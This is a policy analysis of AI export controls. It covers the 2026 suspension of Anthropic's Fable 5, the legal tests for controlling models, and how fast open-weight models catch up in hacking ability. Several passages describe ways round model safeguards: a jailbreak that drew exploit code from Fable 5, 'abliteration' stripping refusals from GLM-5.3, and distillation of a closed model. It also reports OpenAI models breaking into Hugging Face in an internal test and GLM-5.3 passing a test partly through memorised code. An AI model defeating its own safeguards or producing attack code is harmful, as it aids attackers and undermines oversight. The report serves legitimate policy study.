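Officials wrote the export-control lists mainly for physical goods and the information needed to make them. To decide whether a list covers an algorithm, training data or a finished model, a licensing officer has to treat the item as either "software" or "technology", and each category has its own test.

A control list can cover software by describing its technical features, or by including any software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Controls on technology cover only information "required" to achieve the performance that put an item on the list. If a list covers drones that fly more than 300 kilometres, for example, a method of extending a drone's range to 400 kilometres is required technology, but instructions for painting the drone are not. Software that anyone can buy without restriction is generally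 exempt, and so is anything in the public domain. SIPRI notes that some states interpret these phrases more strictly than others, so the same file might need a licence in one country but not another.

Export controls almost never cover a basic learning algorithm. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, is in textbooks and therefore in the public domain. Even a secret algorithm would usually fail the "required" test, because the same procedure can train both a missile's guidance system and a spam filter.

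A labelled targeting dataset is harder to classify. Suppose an arms company collects 200,000 infrared images of military vehicles and labels each vehicle by type to train a missile to tell a tank from a lorry. The choice of images and the labels reveal much more about the dataset's purpose than the raw images do. If the missile could not reach its listed performance without this dataset, the dataset is probably required technology. SIPRI points out that many arms producers label their own data or commission it, which makes the purpose easier to establish. A public collection of street photographs would stay exempt even if the same company used it for the same missile.

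A general chatbot is not specially designed for any weapon, even if an army uses it to plan attacks. A catch-all control could still apply if, for instance, the chatbot were being sent to a nuclear weapons programme. But SIPRI warns that governments could not control every transfer of general-purpose models without seriously disrupting AI development and ordinary trade.

The easiest case is a model trained to guide a particular weapon, such as a missile. It is software specially designed for a controlled item, so exporting it requires a licence, much as exporting the weapon does. Many such models will start from an open-weight model that anyone can download. A company that trains the open model further on its own infrared images has modified it for the missile, so the new version is controlled unless the company publishes it. The original model remains exempt, though it supplies most of the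 new version's general ability.

Export controls on AI models are hard to enforce however the models are classified. Companies send models and data over networks, where customs officers can't see them, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. SIPRI suggests that states publish their interpretations of the tests and add list entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. The general chatbot fits the tests worst of the four examples, but Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June order, was a general chatbot.

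### From shutdown to release

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. That Friday it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

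Commerce used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports without changing the published rules. The letter amounted to a ban because Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers the same day and left its other models running. Checking passports would have been slow for what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of users. It would also have stopped honest foreign users more reliably than the distillers who had been opening accounts under false names.

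On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent another letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed barred, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

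Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

How the models returned suggests that the government was willing to accept either vetted users or strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, came back first, but only for named organisations. Fable 5 came back for the general public after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

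### The disputed trigger

Commerce did not publish its first letter, and Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern. Most of the public account therefore comes from press reports and from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the danger.

There is little dispute that researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that the government learned of it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the warning came through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

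Accounts differ on how serious this was. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq and relying on press reports, describes a way to reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

Anthropic tested its own claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including a Chinese open-weight one, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. This is good evidence that the reported results gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says it unlocked only one kind of routine defensive work.

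*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) records two further disagreements. A security researcher who saw the work rejects the word "jailbreak", the usual term for getting round a model's safeguards, and calls the work defensive research. The other disagreement concerns a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would distil the model. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If the report is right, it would explain why the order singled out foreigners. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain this well, since an American could have used the same technique to attack a bank.

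Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

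### When a model is dangerous enough

Hoefer describes two tests a government could use to decide whether to control a model. Under the first, it controls a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. Under the second, it controls any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic based its argument on the first test. A government that waits for proof of added danger may act too late, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But under the second test, almost every frontier model could need a licence. Hoefer adds that agencies may lack the detailed, current knowledge of the world's models needed to judge added danger, so they will be drawn towards the second test, which is simpler and broader.

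The June settlement looks more like the broader test. Anthropic blocked something that Haiku 4.5 could also do, which caused some problems for ordinary programmers. That may have been a reasonable compromise to get the models back online, but it gives other companies little idea of what would trigger a similar order.

Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score four things:

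- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would help officials tell minor problems from emergencies, but the companies drafting it would all benefit from a high threshold for government action.

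Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models in the temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. If BIS also published the technical parameters that concern it, companies could see before a launch whether they needed a licence. They could also challenge a published rule more easily than a private letter.

### Is using a model an export?

In an ordinary export, an item crosses a border, but when somebody in Toronto uses Claude, the weights stay on a server and only questions and answers travel. Export law also covers some transfers that cross no border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used this term, which suggests that Commerce saw use of Mythos 5 as a release of technology.

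This departed from BIS's earlier advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. As recently as January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. Companies that sell software over the internet to foreign customers have built their businesses on this view.

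Commerce gave two legal grounds for the June letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several weak points in Commerce's legal position. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it could not have meant AI models of this kind. Technology also has to be required for some other item, and Commerce did not identify one. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Commerce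 used it to require a licence for every foreign person.

The government's best argument is that export controls would fail in their purpose if they covered only the movement of files. A company could then lawfully provide through a web page the same abilities it was forbidden to provide on a disk. A foreign intelligence officer who can direct a powerful hacking model gets much of the benefit of owning it, and he can also collect its answers to train his own.

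That is a strong argument for giving the government the power, but a weaker one for concluding that existing law already grants it. A narrower theory would fit the law better. Some answers, such as detailed instructions for a controlled weapon, might themselves be controlled technology, and sending one to a foreigner would then be an export in the ordinary sense. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could not easily justify an order that also stopped a Canadian from using the model to draft a letter.

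The November 2026 rule on rented chips raises a similar problem, but the government has a stronger legal case there because the chips cross a border. BIS can attach a condition to the hardware and hold whoever has it responsible. Fable 5 ran on servers in the United States, so no American item reached the foreign user. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of the chip rule, so the legal basis for controlling remote use of a model is probably even weaker.

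### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic was not a party to the suit but was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

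Legion asked the judge to set aside the order, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The facts suited this argument well, since Canadian programmers writing legal software have little to do with Russian or Chinese military intelligence.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, argued that every company building on American AI still faces the same risk of sudden disruption. If Commerce lifts an order within weeks, a customer has little left to sue over, and the department can send a similar letter to another company even though no court has considered the first.

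Congress could settle the question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives approved on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with chips, but the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of any "item" under American export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. An item can be hardware, software or technology. If a model or its weights count as an item, the bill would cover a person in Toronto using Claude, and apparently also a Canadian in Ohio using it on a server in Virginia.

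Under the bill's one condition, the commerce secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. He would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, but would not need their approval.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. As of 17 November the Senate had not passed the bill, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and congressional leaders have since left it out of the chip measures they plan to attach to the defence bill. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

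### What covers a model's weights now

The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the American control list as item 4E091. Sending those weights to any country required a licence, and the control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on American chips. When BIS introduced the control in January 2025, it believed that no existing model met the threshold of 10^26 training operations.

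The entry did not cover published weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher. If the published model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could add about 2 × 10^25.

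This exemption was sensible because there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. It also let foreign developers narrow the American control by publishing stronger models. The number of training operations was a rough measure of a model's power, since a distilled model can perform well after relatively little training.

According to The Vanguard USA, BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. No new entry for weights has replaced 4E091. The remaining rules cover recipients, uses and hardware.

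| Action | When it may need a US licence now |
|---|---|
| Sending closed weights to a company on the Entity List | When the listing covers American technology, as it normally does |
| Sending closed weights to a military-intelligence user in China or Russia | Under the end-use rule that Commerce cited in June |
| Sending closed weights to an ordinary company in a friendly country | Usually not, unless Commerce sends a letter |
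| Training or supplying a model for a Chinese company from a foreign data centre | When the company gets more than 12 million TPP of computing power |
| Letting a foreign customer use a model on an American server | Usually not, but Commerce required it by letter in June 2026 |
| Publishing weights for anyone to download | Usually not |

The fourth row comes closest to a new control on models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for remote access used to train or supply models for restricted-country companies. The rule leaves out data centres in the United States, as National Law Review notes, so it would not stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese company from a data centre in Virginia, although Anthropic's terms of service prohibit this.

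Under the current list, an American company could probably send the complete weights of a frontier model to a business partner in France without a licence, even though in June a French student in Boston could not lawfully ask Fable 5 a question. Commerce could close this gap with another letter, but only if it learned of the transfer in advance.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so companies needed the State Department's permission to send it abroad. President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department, but exporters still faced strict limits.

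US export controls on encryption led companies to make two versions of the same product. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying values on ordinary workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. The weaker protection gave foreign customers a good reason to buy elsewhere.

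The control also failed to contain the software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The rules allowed Americans to export books, so his supporters printed the program's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

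Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing requirement violated his freedom of speech. The full court withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court decided. A few months later another appeals court held that source code is protected speech. Hoefer is right that the encryption suits settled that governments can control intangible code, but they left open how far the Constitution limits the control of published code.

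Open-weight models closely resemble PGP, because no government can recover the files once they have spread. A developer who needed a licence to publish weights could argue, as Bernstein did for source code, that publication is protected speech. The argument would be weaker for weights, because people do not read them to learn what their author thinks, as programmers do when they read and discuss source code.

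Export controls on closed models can work for a time in a way that encryption controls could not. Netscape could not disable a browser that a customer had already downloaded, whereas Anthropic cut off access worldwide in one evening. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published mathematics with very little equipment, but training a rival to Fable 5 takes thousands of chips. The controls may still drive customers to foreign products, as the browser with weak encryption did.

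### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The closest precedent for the Fable 5 dispute is the Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools. In December 2013, after reports that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, its members agreed to control systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software". The term roughly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run somebody else's instructions. The control also covered technology for developing such software.

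Security researchers protested when BIS proposed American rules in May 2015. When they find a flaw, they often write code to show that an attacker could use it and send that code to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the proposal, sending it could have required a licence. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. BIS withdrew the plan, and the United States returned to the Wassenaar members, who agreed exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

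The Amazon case raised the same difficulty. Finding a flaw and showing that it is real can be the first step in either a repair or an attack, and a model's safeguards must distinguish between the two on the basis of a few prompts. The Wassenaar members addressed this difficulty by exempting particular activities, such as reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. AI companies could do something similar by giving known defenders a less restricted model, broadly as Anthropic already does with Mythos 5.

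The 2013 control would still miss most AI models, because it depends on the "specially designed" test. A model trained solely to write attack code and sold to police forces would probably fall under the control. Fable 5 would not, even with its safeguards switched off, because Anthropic designed it for general use and its hacking ability comes from general programming skill. A control that covered general models would need a different test, based on what a model can do. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the arrangement is unlikely to agree on such a control soon. Even a control agreed today would not reach American law until about 2035 if it took as long as the one on intrusion software.

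## How much time does restriction buy once strong models are released openly?

A licence requirement on a closed model such as Fable 5 keeps its abilities from barred users only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. Measurements of this delay from 2026 range from two to seven months, depending on the ability and the counting method.

### Why nobody can undo a release

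In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way round it, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights also makes classifiers like the ones that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 ineffective, because anyone running the model themselves can leave them out.

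Refusal training travels with the weights, but users can undo it. Anthropic tried this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, using "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this weakened the refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities. Within days of the tests, other people had posted copies online with the safeguards removed, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Нов китайски AI модел показва опасен потенциал за откриване на слабости*.

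Open release also spreads whatever a developer gained by distillation. TechInformed reports that Moonshot, which allegedly trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5, later published K3's weights under its own licence. It had planned to publish them by 27 July, 48 days after Fable 5's launch, and the Commerce Department's order had kept Fable 5 offline for 18 of those days. If the allegation is right, some of Fable 5's ability became publicly available less than two months after its launch.

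### Testing Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking skills. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as an online service and just before the planned release of the weights.

One test, ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and asks it to build an attack from each. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, such as crashing the software, then reading and writing its memory, and finally achieving "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any instructions. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never achieved arbitrary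 code execution, which the strongest closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps and could complete the takeover in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3 averaged 17 steps and completed one attempt in ten, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps.

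The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That is the right way to compare the models' skill, but it exaggerates K3's disadvantage for a criminal with an ordinary account. The closed models sold to the public have their safeguards on, whereas K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers set. K3 may therefore have been more useful to such a criminal.

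The test network had a deliberate route in and no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The two bodies could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall skill has a wide margin of error.

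### From April to July

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. K3 later faced the same network. Both reports give the same name, 32 steps, an estimate of 20 hours' human work and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

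K3 appeared 100 days after Mythos Preview, and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights 111 days after Mythos Preview. This suggests that by limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic gave defenders about three and a half months before anyone could download a model able to finish the network.

That estimate depends heavily on luck. A model with a 10% success rate will fail all ten attempts in about a third of such tests (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If that had happened in July, the testers would have reported no completed run, and the interval would have looked longer than 111 days, by an unknown amount. One success in ten is also compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so K3 could have been nearly as reliable as Mythos Preview or far worse.

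The average number of steps depends less on chance, and it suggests a longer delay. K3 averaged 17 steps, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and just ahead of the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, five to six months before K3's weights. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that by May a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the network six times in ten and finished a second network that no model had completed before.

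The delay was different again for writing attacks. K3 could not produce a complete attack, but GLM-5.3 could a few weeks later. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test after four to five months. Anthropic has a commercial reason to portray open rivals as dangerous, though the result is unflattering to its own restricted model. GLM-5.3 may still have trailed the best closed models of the summer. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the strongest models in the government test reached full code execution on about half the flaws. The two tests may have counted success differently, however.

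### How other researchers measure the gap

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones in general ability is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests, and counts from the day the open weights became public. Epoch AI uses its own similar index and averages the gap over time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need (described in Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

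AISI's study of hacking ability tested models on 70 separate problems and on simulated networks. It covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but not K3. Epoch AI has since built a hacking index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 95 days for Kimi K3; 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 |
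| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla | General, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap AISI measures has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows no such narrowing in general ability, with a gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put the 2024 gap at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Open models have thus come much closer since 2024, but they have not clearly gained more ground on general ability during the past year.

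In most of these measures, open models lag closed ones by longer in hacking than in general ability. A likely reason is that closed models refuse many requests for attacks, so a developer training a model on their outputs can collect plenty of ordinary programming answers but few complete exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training, known as distillation, may explain K3's weakness on the hardest attacks. If so, closed models' safeguards slow the spread of hacking skill as well as blocking individual requests. Even so, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits soon afterwards, regardless of how it was trained.

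The gap also shrinks when a strong open model appears and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no stronger open model had come out. Quoting only the gap at release makes open models look closer than they usually are. ChinaTalk and Raschka both note that unreleased models may make the real lead longer, but these models help defenders only if the laboratories let them use the models.

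Test scores can also overstate a model's skill. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw, but it could not do this with a program it has never seen. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memorisation makes the tests less reliable in general more than it changes the gap between open and closed models.

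Having a model's weights also doesn't guarantee being able to run it. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A small armed group probably could not run K3 itself, although it could pay a hosting company that does little to check its customers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less, so the group might be able to run an equally capable model on its own machine after that long.

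None of these figures isolates the effect of government policy. The gap exists only because laboratories keep their best models closed, and it would vanish if every laboratory published its weights on the day it finished a model. Chip controls and defences against distillation lengthen the gap by an amount that nobody can observe directly. Estimates by the Institute for Progress suggest that this amount could be several months, and that distillation shortens the gap by several months.

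### The argument for denial

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small hostile states altogether. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, they think governments should restrict it where the harm could become catastrophic, but they consider the right policy debatable where the harm would stay local.

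They put engineered viruses in the last group. A virus copies itself, whereas researchers have to develop a vaccine, test it and deliver it to millions of people, and many viruses still have no cure. They also worry about attacks on power and water systems. Operators sometimes leave software without updates for years or decades, because they cannot stop the machinery or because the software's maker has closed. An attacker searching with an AI model needs to find only one flaw that the operator hasn't fixed.

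Hendrycks and colleagues fear publication more than espionage. They consider it implausible that companies could keep out the best intelligence services without crippling their own research, and would settle for security against well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release weights on principle. A rival superpower that steals a model has reasons not to start an epidemic, which would also kill its own people. Once a developer publishes the model, groups without such reasons can use it. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

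Their plan also relies on tracking chips and checking users' identities. Those measures constrain the training of new models and the use of closed services, but do little about a published model, which a group can run on rented servers or a few second-hand chips. Nor could the United States enforce a ban on open release by itself, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Washington has also done little about open models at home. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly covers only closed ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

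### The argument for using the time to prepare

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replies directly to Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists carry out attacks that existing defences would not reliably stop, but she objects to the aim of keeping that ability from them indefinitely.

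Toner's reason is that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can track who is building the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop anyone from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

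On problems that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per problem at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28, at advertised prices, for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was released five months later and cost about one forty-fifth as much.

Toner calls the interval between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as examples of the scale of effort required. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024)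 had earlier urged governments to reduce the harm a dangerous ability does after it spreads, because limiting its spread gets harder as more developers emerge and also blocks good uses.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner supports keeping the strongest new models private for a while, since each month of delay lengthens the buffer. She also finds that many people who speak of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only to postpone open releases by a year or two. The camps disagree mainly about abilities that no amount of preparation could protect against. Hendrycks and colleagues want a permanent ban on those, while Toner expects any ban to require intrusive surveillance and still fail eventually.

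The gap of four to seven months measured in 2026 supports Toner's view that restriction cannot last, but it also leaves very little time to do what she recommends. A water company that has not changed its control software for ten years will not replace it in that time, and a new vaccine takes even longer. Toner admits that her approach may fail if progress is very fast.

Software companies can move faster, and they have used some of the time. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms. A paper quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* found that these firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms that were barred from the programme. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants,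 so they may have been improving faster anyway, but even the smaller gain is substantial.

Finding a flaw protects users only after they install the repair. Firefox's source code is public, so Mozilla's repairs become visible before the updated browser reaches its 200 million users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such repairs to GLM-5.3. The model worked out which flaws they fixed and built attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a malicious web page, the attacker could read their files and saved passwords. Repairing more flaws in public during the time that restriction buys therefore gives more clues to people with open models, unless defenders also shorten the wait between publishing a repair and delivering it.

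Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his earlier view after a wave of serious flaw disclosures that some programmers called "Black October". He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but he read reports of overstretched emergency security teams partly as a sign that the system was working, since people were rushing to repair the internet.

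### What open models are good for

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can examine and alter the weights, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own. The maker of an open model cannot change or withdraw the copy a customer already has. This has mattered more since June, when every Fable 5 customer lost access in one evening because of a single government letter.

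Open models also put pressure on prices. Revolut, a British financial company, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. But much of this benefit goes to the Chinese laboratories whose models people choose. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

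Smaller states have a further reason to want open models. The American companies give their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and ORF Middle East argues that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. It thinks open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in most countries for now. During an internal test in July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence because it had no access to a good enough closed model. Open models are not far behind the restricted ones at hacking. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, an open DeepSeek model met 73% of its goals in attacking simulated networks, at $2 to $3 per attempt. OpenAI's restricted model met 81%, at $17 to $46.

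Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could start using a new model during an attack. A rural hospital needs someone else to do that, and would gain little from having the model's weights.

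Advocates of denial have a stronger reply for biology than for hacking. A hospital with weak computers can at least install repairs, and the same model that finds a flaw can help to write one. A model that guides a novice in making a virus does not offer the public any comparably quick protection. Virology is also easier to hold back, because a developer could leave detailed virology out of a model's training and still publish a model that programs well. It could hardly remove knowledge of how software breaks without also removing knowledge of how to fix it. A ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would therefore take little away from most users of open models, whereas a ban on publishing models that can hack well would soon cover almost every strong programming model.

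## How do defence, intelligence and civilian bodies work together within a country?

A government that wants to hold a model back, or to use the months before its abilities spread, needs to know what the model can do, who wants it and how they might get it. No public body knows all of this, and companies have some of the most useful information.

### Who knows what

| Body | What it knows best | What it usually cannot see |
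|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | What foreign governments and companies intend | How customers use a domestic company's service |
| AI and chip companies | Their own models, account logs and sales | Who is behind a false account or a shell company |
| Trade ministries | Licence applications, with the buyer and the declared use | Sales that need no licence, and what happens to goods after delivery |
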